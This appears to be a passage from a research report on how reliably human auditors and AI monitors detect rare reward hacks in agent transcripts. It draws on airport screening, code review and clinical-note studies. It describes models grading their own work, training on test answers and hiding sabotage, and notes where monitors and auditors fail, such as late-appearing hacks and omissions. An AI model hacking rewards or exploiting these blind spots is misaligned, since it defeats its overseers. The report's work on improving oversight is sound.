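About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners detected fewer than 90% of them. That is enough for a first indication. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. On average, a reliability of 0.8 took 214 planted threats and 0.9 took 481. These numbers follow a standard formula, in which r₁ is the reliability of a test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long:

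r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes almost four times as many seeds. If 2% of transcripts are seeds, an auditor has to read 5,000 transcripts to see 100 seeds, which takes more than 400 hours. An employer who only wants the hit rate of the whole audit can pool results across auditors, since five auditors with 20 seeds each provide 100.

Seeds also become less informative when they are too easy. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 planted threats per screener in the first half-year of the airport data and 189 in the last. By then screeners were detecting more of the threats, so their scores bunched near the top. It is unclear from the data whether they had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

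Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found the same problem in a smaller study. The 333 screeners of cabin bags detected nearly all the planted threats, and the correlation between their hit rates on odd and even days was only 0.33 after seven months. For the 74 screeners of checked bags, who saw harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six months.

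The system for checked bags also planted harmless bags, which let the researchers measure false alarms. Screeners differed substantially in how many they raised. An auditor who reports every transcript will find every seeded defect, so comparing auditors requires their false-alarm rates as well as their hit rates.

### Checking planted threats against real objects

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at recognising seeds. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited objects through the checkpoint. Screeners found the object in 79% of the tests. Those whose hit rate for planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a relationship between scores on planted threats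 and covert-test results in one data set but not in another.

Screeners found a smaller share of the real objects than of the planted threats. Seeds may therefore work for comparing auditors or tracking one team over time, but still overstate the share of real hacks that auditors find. If auditors found 90% of the seeds but 79% of the real hacks, Mills's formula would underestimate the total number of hacks by about 12%. Covert tests are also an imperfect check, because the airport's own staff decided what to hide and where.

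An employer could run a similar check on an audit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to build known loopholes into an environment so that software can detect with certainty whether a model has exploited one. The employer then knows which transcripts contain these hacks, which the model produced by itself. If auditors find far fewer of them than of the ordinary seeds, the seeds are too easy to find. This check covers only loopholes that an engineer has thought of.

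### Visible flaws and simple surroundings

Published figures for the share of planted threats that look unrealistic include about one in six, a quarter and a third. All three come from the ratings of 600 images that Riz à Porta and colleagues collected for their 2022 study, and they differ because each covers different flaws.

| What counts as unrealistic | All images | Threat inside a bag | Threat on loose items in a tray |
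|---|---|---|---|
| Threat in an impossible place, such as through a shoe heel | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Threat badly aligned with the items around it | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Any visible flaw of this kind | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Implausible scene | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any visible flaw or implausible scene | 34% | 8% | 65% |

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how much the flaws helped screeners. They had 83 screeners search images from the same set of 600, some with the planted threat and some without. Screeners detected badly aligned threats about 6.5 percentage points more often, perhaps because an object at an odd angle is more noticeable. Impossible placement made no detectable difference. Since about one in six images had bad alignment, removing this flaw would lower the airport's hit rate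 by only about one point, from 88.3% to 87.2%.

Simple surroundings had a much larger effect. When the researchers excluded images with few other items, the hit rate was about ten points lower. Other differences between the images may have contributed.

This suggests that checking seeds for clumsy edits is not enough in an audit. If most seeds are in short, tidy transcripts while real hacks are often in long, messy ones, the measured hit rate will be too high even if every seed looks authentic.

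### Estimating misses from the overlap between two auditors

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the number of missed hacks without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of the animals in a second catch have marks. In an audit, two people read the same transcripts independently. The hacks that auditor A finds serve as the marked animals, and the share of them that auditor B also finds is an estimate of B's hit rate. Dividing B's finds by this rate gives

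estimated hacks = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

This is Mills's method with the defects A found in place of the seeds. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* credits the two-person version to M. Hyman, while Briand and colleagues credit a similar method to Basin, who described it in 1973. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied it in 1992 to software inspections, in which people read documents or code to find faults.

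The formula is accurate only if A is equally likely to find a hack whether or not B finds it. In each row of the table, the set contains 50 hacks and each auditor finds 30 of them on average.

| Each auditor's chance of finding a hack | Found by both, on average | Estimated hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every hack | 18 | 50 |
| 90% for 25 hacks and 30% for the other 25, the same ones for both auditors | 22.5 | 40 |
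| 75% for 40 hacks and zero for the other 10, the same ones for both auditors | 22.5 | 40 |
| 90% for 25 hacks and 30% for the other 25, with the auditors' strengths reversed | 13.5 | 67 |

Shared blind spots increase the overlap between auditors' findings and make the estimate too low. If both auditors would always miss ten hacks, the estimate includes only the other 40. When auditors have different strengths, their findings overlap less and the estimate is too high. Two people with the same training and the same examples of hacks are more likely to share blind spots.

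Briand and colleagues tested the method on written software requirements, which are closer to transcripts than X-ray images are. NASA software professionals searched four documents, each in two versions, for defects. One document described a cash machine and had 29 known defects in 17 pages. The researchers compared several variants of the method, including some that allow for differences between defects or between readers. Most estimates were too low, and no variant was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. With four or five, the best variants allowed some defects to be harder to find than others, and their typical error was between 5% and 16%. The true errors may have been larger, because the known defects in some documents were only those found later in development.

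Reading all 10,000 transcripts four times would take more than 3,300 hours. Reading only the 540 transcripts the monitor flagged four times would take 180 hours, but the result would not cover the hacks the monitor missed.

An employer could also use seeds to find out whether two auditors tend to miss the same hacks. If each misses 30 of 100 seeds and their errors are independent, they will have about nine misses in common. If they have 20 in common, the overlap formula will probably underestimate the number of real hacks.

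### What makes a seed a fair yardstick

Seeded hacks should be as hard to detect as the real hacks they represent. Hacks from real models are a good starting point, and *Terminal Wrench* (2026) has collected 3,632 transcripts in which AI agents exploited flaws in 331 environments. But real hacks of the right kind may be scarce. According to *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), earlier researchers studied only a few kinds of hack and had trouble obtaining natural examples, so its dataset consists of artificial ones. Collections of real hacks also leave out those that nobody has noticed, so the hacks they contain may be easier to find than the ones auditors miss.

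Seeds should resemble the surrounding transcripts in length, formatting and coding style, and come from the same environments, so that auditors can't recognise them as plants. The agent's commentary can also affect how easily a hack is detected. *Terminal Wrench* reports that GPT-5.4, scoring transcripts for suspicious behaviour at a 5% false-alarm rate on legitimate ones, caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's full commentary, but only 44% when it saw just the commands and their results. People may differ from GPT-5.4, but an employer who plants only hacks that the agent openly describes will probably overestimate how many undeclared hacks the auditors find.

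Seeds also need to vary in kind and difficulty. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* sorts its artificial hacks into 54 subcategories and reports that AI models have much more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the code's syntax. If auditors show a similar gap, one overall hit rate can be misleading. Suppose they find 48 of 50 obvious seeds and 22 of 50 subtle ones, which is 70% overall, along with 35 real hacks. The overall rate gives an estimate of 50 real hacks in total. Separate calculations for obvious and subtle hacks also give 50 if the auditors found 24 obvious hacks and 11 subtle ones, but about 73 if they found 5 obvious hacks and 30 subtle ones.

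A seed can also interfere with a real hack. In the experiment with 408 faulty programs, a planted error occasionally corrected one of the programmer's own errors. In an audit, an engineer might unknowingly insert a seed into a transcript that already contains a hack. Asking auditors to mark the suspicious passage would show whether they had found the seed or the real hack.

Engineers have to remove every seed before anyone uses the outputs for training. A planted fault left in software harms one program, but a seeded hack left in the training data with a high score could teach a model to hack, and the habit might spread to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) investigates this spread by taking models that learned to hack in a controlled environment and testing them on more realistic coding problems. The safest arrangement is to plant seeds only in the auditors' copy of the transcripts and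 to keep a list of them that the auditors cannot see.

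## Studies of people checking text, code and AI output

No published experiment seems to have varied how common reward hacks are and measured how many human auditors find. Researchers do have people read transcripts for hacks, but mostly to check an automatic detector. For *hacktrace* (2026), which tests detectors of coding shortcuts, an annotator who had not seen the existing labels judged 305 transcripts. The researchers chose the sample to cover every label category, so the results cannot show how well the annotator would do at the natural rate of hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, cautions that its figures come from AI judges and do not measure the chance that a human monitor would detect an exploit.

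The closest evidence comes from studies of people checking emails, code and AI-written drafts, because they have to read and reason as auditors do. In most of these studies, errors were far more common than one in 200, and people still missed many of them.

### Malicious emails at different rates

The most direct test of rarity with written material is an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018). According to the review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, participants each sorted 300 emails as malicious or legitimate. The share of malicious emails was 20%, 5% or 1%, depending on the group, so people in the 1% group saw only three. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, much as detection did in Mitroff and Biggs's airport game.

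Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the finding with real emails, and more of them. Malicious emails made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the total, depending on the group. The groups did not differ significantly in miss rate, criterion or sensitivity.

Wei's non-significant result is some reason to doubt that rarity has an effect, because the shift in criterion in image searches is usually large enough to show up with a few dozen people per group. But it does not rule out an effect, especially when people meet so few targets. The effect may also depend on whether people know how rare the targets are. In Cox's letter searches, people who got no feedback did not miss reliably more targets when targets were rare. With one positive result and one null result, it is likely but not certain that rarity makes people miss more targets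 in text.

### Defects in code

In code review, developers read a change to a program before it takes effect. This resembles reading a transcript of a coding task, except that the colleague who wrote the change was normally trying to do the job. No code-review experiment seems to have varied the defect rate either, but researchers have studied the order in which reviewers see the files.

In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues had 106 developers review a code change spanning five short files. Without telling the developers, they planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for some developers, chosen at random. Developers had 64% lower odds of finding one of the defects when its file came last. For example, if half of them found it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the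 other defect.

The defect that developers overlooked in the last file was a discount rule that left out one level of customer, which a reader could notice only by comparing the code with the description above it. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, a common slip that is visible in the code alone. The difference may be a coincidence, since there were only two defects. But readers whose attention is fading may still recognise familiar slips after they stop comparing the code with its purpose, and catching subtle hacks often requires that comparison. The change was only about 250 lines long, so attention may fade within a single transcript as well as over a session.

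Fregnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real reviews. In 219,476 proposed changes from 138 Java projects, files near the top of the list received more comments, even after they controlled for factors such as the number of added lines. Comments are only a rough measure of how carefully reviewers read a file.

Fregnan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which reviewers saw a comment that pointed out one bug in the code. The comment reminded reviewers of bugs they do not usually look for. Spadini and colleagues had expected reviewers to look for more bugs of the same type and overlook other types, but this did not happen. So seeding one kind of hack may not make auditors overlook other kinds, although it might not help auditors find them either.

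*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews in which Chromium OS developers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change covered more directories, when they had done more reviews in total, and when the review was shorter. The researchers recommend balancing workloads to avoid fatigue. But a reviewer's total number of reviews is a poor measure of tiredness in a given session, and experienced reviewers may get the hardest changes.

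### Errors in AI-written drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-written draft reply that the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Each was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

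Errors appeared in 22% of these drafts, over 40 times the prevalence of hacks in the standing example, so people can miss most errors even when they are common. However, the physicians' main job was to answer patients, while an auditor's only job is to find hacks.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. AI judges were much worse at catching omissions than errors. Fox and colleagues gave them pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one flaw, so guessing would rank the flawed note lower 50% of the time. The judges ranked it lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact.

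Some reward hacks are also omissions, such as when a model reports that it tested its work but never ran the tests. If AI monitors are weak at noticing what is missing, human auditors may help most with these hacks. This inference is tentative because the physicians and the judges did different tasks.

The judges improved when Fox and colleagues had them list the facts that the consultation established and then check the note for each one. One version of this method detected 24.6% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. Another detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. An auditor could write down the steps a task requires before opening the transcript, then look for evidence of each one. This would also counter the tendency to stop comparing code with its purpose, but it needs testing with people.

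People catch most errors in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites evidence that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students* reports that instructors corrected most of the ten errors found in 117 pieces of AI-written feedback. These reviewers may have known what the text should say because they had heard or taken part in the conversation. An auditor has no such memory of the task, but a correct reference solution could serve the same purpose.

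How much people edit is a poor guide to how well they check. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written notes unchanged. The average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that light editing can mean either that the drafts were accurate or that nobody read them carefully. Similarly, an auditor may report very few hacks because there were few to find or because the auditor didn't check carefully.

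The same paper describes a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the two disagreed, the person was wrong nearly half the time. When an auditor dismisses a monitor's flag, an employer should therefore have a third reader decide whether the flag was correct, at least for a sample of cases.

### A model that checks less when errors are rare

Since AI models now do much of the reading, it matters whether they also check less when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reviewed financial briefs with nine figures each, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. It could look up the source of each figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error that got through as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take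 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs contain an error (27 ÷ 600).

When Lijo told the model the true error rate, its checking dropped abruptly as errors became rarer. At error rates of 10% and above, it always checked every figure. At 5% it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 2% it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. It seldom did a partial check, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the planted errors.

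In another part of the experiment, Lijo told the model that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when the model had the true rate. The model corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so every miss came from failing to look up such a line. A warning that the stated rate was unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

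These results come from one model following the figures for time lost in its instructions, so they are not evidence about people. They also do not show how many errors get through when errors are rare, because the sets contained no wrong briefs at the 2% rate and only one at 5%. But they are a warning for laboratories that use models as reviewers. With the same figures and a stated rate of 0.5%, a full check would be worthwhile only if a missed error wasted more than 90 hours. A laboratory that wants its model to check every transcript should require specific checks rather than let the model decide how thoroughly to check based on its estimate of how common hacks are.

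Lijo's theory of checking uses the random-search formula from the section on detection theory and gives the same best stopping time. Suppose again that finding a hack is worth 40 hours and that τ, the average time to reach one, is five minutes.

| Hacks among 10,000 transcripts | Best reading time per transcript | Hacks not reached | Share not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15.9 minutes | 21 | 4% |
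| 50 | 4.4 minutes | 21 | 42% |

If engineers repair enough flaws to cut the number of hacks from 500 to 50, the auditor saves over 1,900 hours of reading but still fails to reach about 21 hacks, because the shorter reading time exactly offsets the smaller number of hacks. The number of unreached hacks falls only when hacks become so rare that reading is no longer worthwhile, or when auditors can find each hack faster.

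The theory also predicts how much is lost when an auditor expects the wrong prevalence. If 5% of transcripts contain a hack and the auditor expects 0.5%, the extra misses are equivalent to losing about 33 minutes per transcript, after subtracting the reading time saved. Expecting 50% would lose only seven minutes. But if the true prevalence is 0.5%, expecting 5% still loses seven minutes, while expecting 0.05% loses less than three. Deliberately giving auditors a high estimate is therefore safer only when hacks may be fairly common.

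### Labels and monitors on real agent transcripts

In October 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 natural examples of reward hacking, which METR defines broadly as attempts to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. METR found them by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having AI models help classify transcripts. A person then reviewed every suspected hack.

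These methods are more likely to find conspicuous hacks. A word search would miss most of the early hacks that EleutherAI studied, and checking for unusual scores doesn't help when a hack earns the same full marks as an honest solution. METR warns that the frequency of labels in MALT does not show how common the behaviours are.

METR's MALT dataset includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes to be clean but that nobody has thoroughly checked. Based on the transcripts that people did review, METR expects about 6% of these "clean" labels to be wrong. That is roughly 490 transcripts, almost three times the 171 natural cases of any labelled behaviour that reviewers confirmed. Not all of the 490 would be reward hacks, because MALT also labels behaviours such as giving up early.

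A 6% error rate is a serious problem for anyone who studies rare hacks. If an employer tested auditors on presumed-clean transcripts and counted every report as a false alarm, a perfect auditor would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 6%, three times that of the auditor in the standing example. People need to read the clean transcripts in such a test as carefully as the hacked ones.

On the fully reviewed part of MALT, the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of real cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Letting monitors read the model's reasoning made little difference for reward hacks, but it helped greatly in Baker's and *Terminal Wrench*'s tests. METR suspects that reward hacks are visible in the output anyway. That may be truer of the hacks in MALT than of hacks in general, because people had already found them all.

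Human reading can still help after a monitor has scored every transcript. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to misbehave. The automated auditor's report and average scores revealed only one of the three. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts identified the other two within the two hours allowed.

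The software had scored most of the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averages over about 2,100 transcripts hid their high scores. For example, if 20 transcripts score 10 and the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.07. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts individually avoids this problem, but it cannot reveal hacks that the software scored as harmless.

### How transcripts differ from images

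A screener looks at a bag for a few seconds and a radiologist reads a mammogram in about a minute, but a transcript can take far longer to read. The agent runs in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long software tasks, reach about a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That could be 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. An auditor who spent five minutes on such a run would read less than 0.2% of it. Much of the text is repetitive program output that a person would skip, but somebody has to decide what to skip. In *SWE-Marathon*, an AI judge gave each of the 1,300 runs a suspicion score.

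Length matters more because hacks often appear late. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at runs in which models hacked without being told to, and identified the first visible sign of the hack in 51 of them. The median position of that sign was 71% of the way through the transcript. An auditor who stopped reading each transcript two-thirds of the way through would have seen no sign of 30 of the 51 hacks.

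The steps of a transcript make sense only in order, so an employer cannot shuffle them like the files in a code review. But auditors could read the final output first and work backwards to see how the model produced it. People jump around more when reading code than when reading ordinary prose, according to eye-tracking research that Fregnan and colleagues cite. A fixed route through each transcript could make auditors' searches more systematic.

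Hacks also take many forms, while a radiologist looks for a limited set of abnormalities. In the runs that Huang and colleagues studied, models graded their own work, trained on the test answers, and exploited a lenient rule for combining scores. Models hacked in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks but in only 2.9% of those that asked for a specific piece of software.

An auditor who switches between software and research tasks therefore faces a tenfold change in prevalence. In the skin-lesion experiment, people carried their criterion from one set of pictures into the next. If auditors do the same, they will be too reluctant to report hacks in research tasks after a long run of mostly clean software tasks. Mixing the two kinds would avoid an abrupt change, but auditors would have to remember that the same evidence is more suspicious in a research task than in a software task.

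Whether a line of code is a hack can depend on what the engineer wanted, whereas a baggage screener can recognise a gun without knowing why someone packed the bag. For example, stored answers are cheating in a sorting function but proper in a lookup table. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that auditors with AI help and 90 minutes per research record did little better than chance at identifying the deliberately flawed records, although they knew to expect flaws in half of them.

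Auditors have low sensitivity when the task is hard to understand, and low sensitivity makes rarity much more damaging. In the standing example, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal auditor with a d′ of 2 finds 22 of the 50 hacks, while one with a d′ of 1 finds about two. Assigning auditors to kinds of task they know well may therefore help more than any change to session length.

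The verifier and monitor remove the hacks that are easiest to recognise, so the hacks that reach an auditor are harder to spot as well as rarer. Suppose half of the 50 hacks are crude and half are subtle, and a monitor catches 95% of the crude ones and 40% of the subtle ones. About one crude hack and 15 subtle ones remain. An auditor who recognises 90% of crude hacks and 30% of subtle ones would find 60% of the original 50 but only about 35% of those that remain, even if rarity had no effect. Computer-aided screening doesn't make any individual tumour harder to see, but it could cause a similar problem if the software and the radiologist tend to miss the same tumours.

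Transcripts also have advantages over images. Auditors can search them for a file name or ask a model to explain an unfamiliar command. They can get more information by running a suspicious program on fresh inputs, which a radiologist cannot do by looking at a mammogram for longer.
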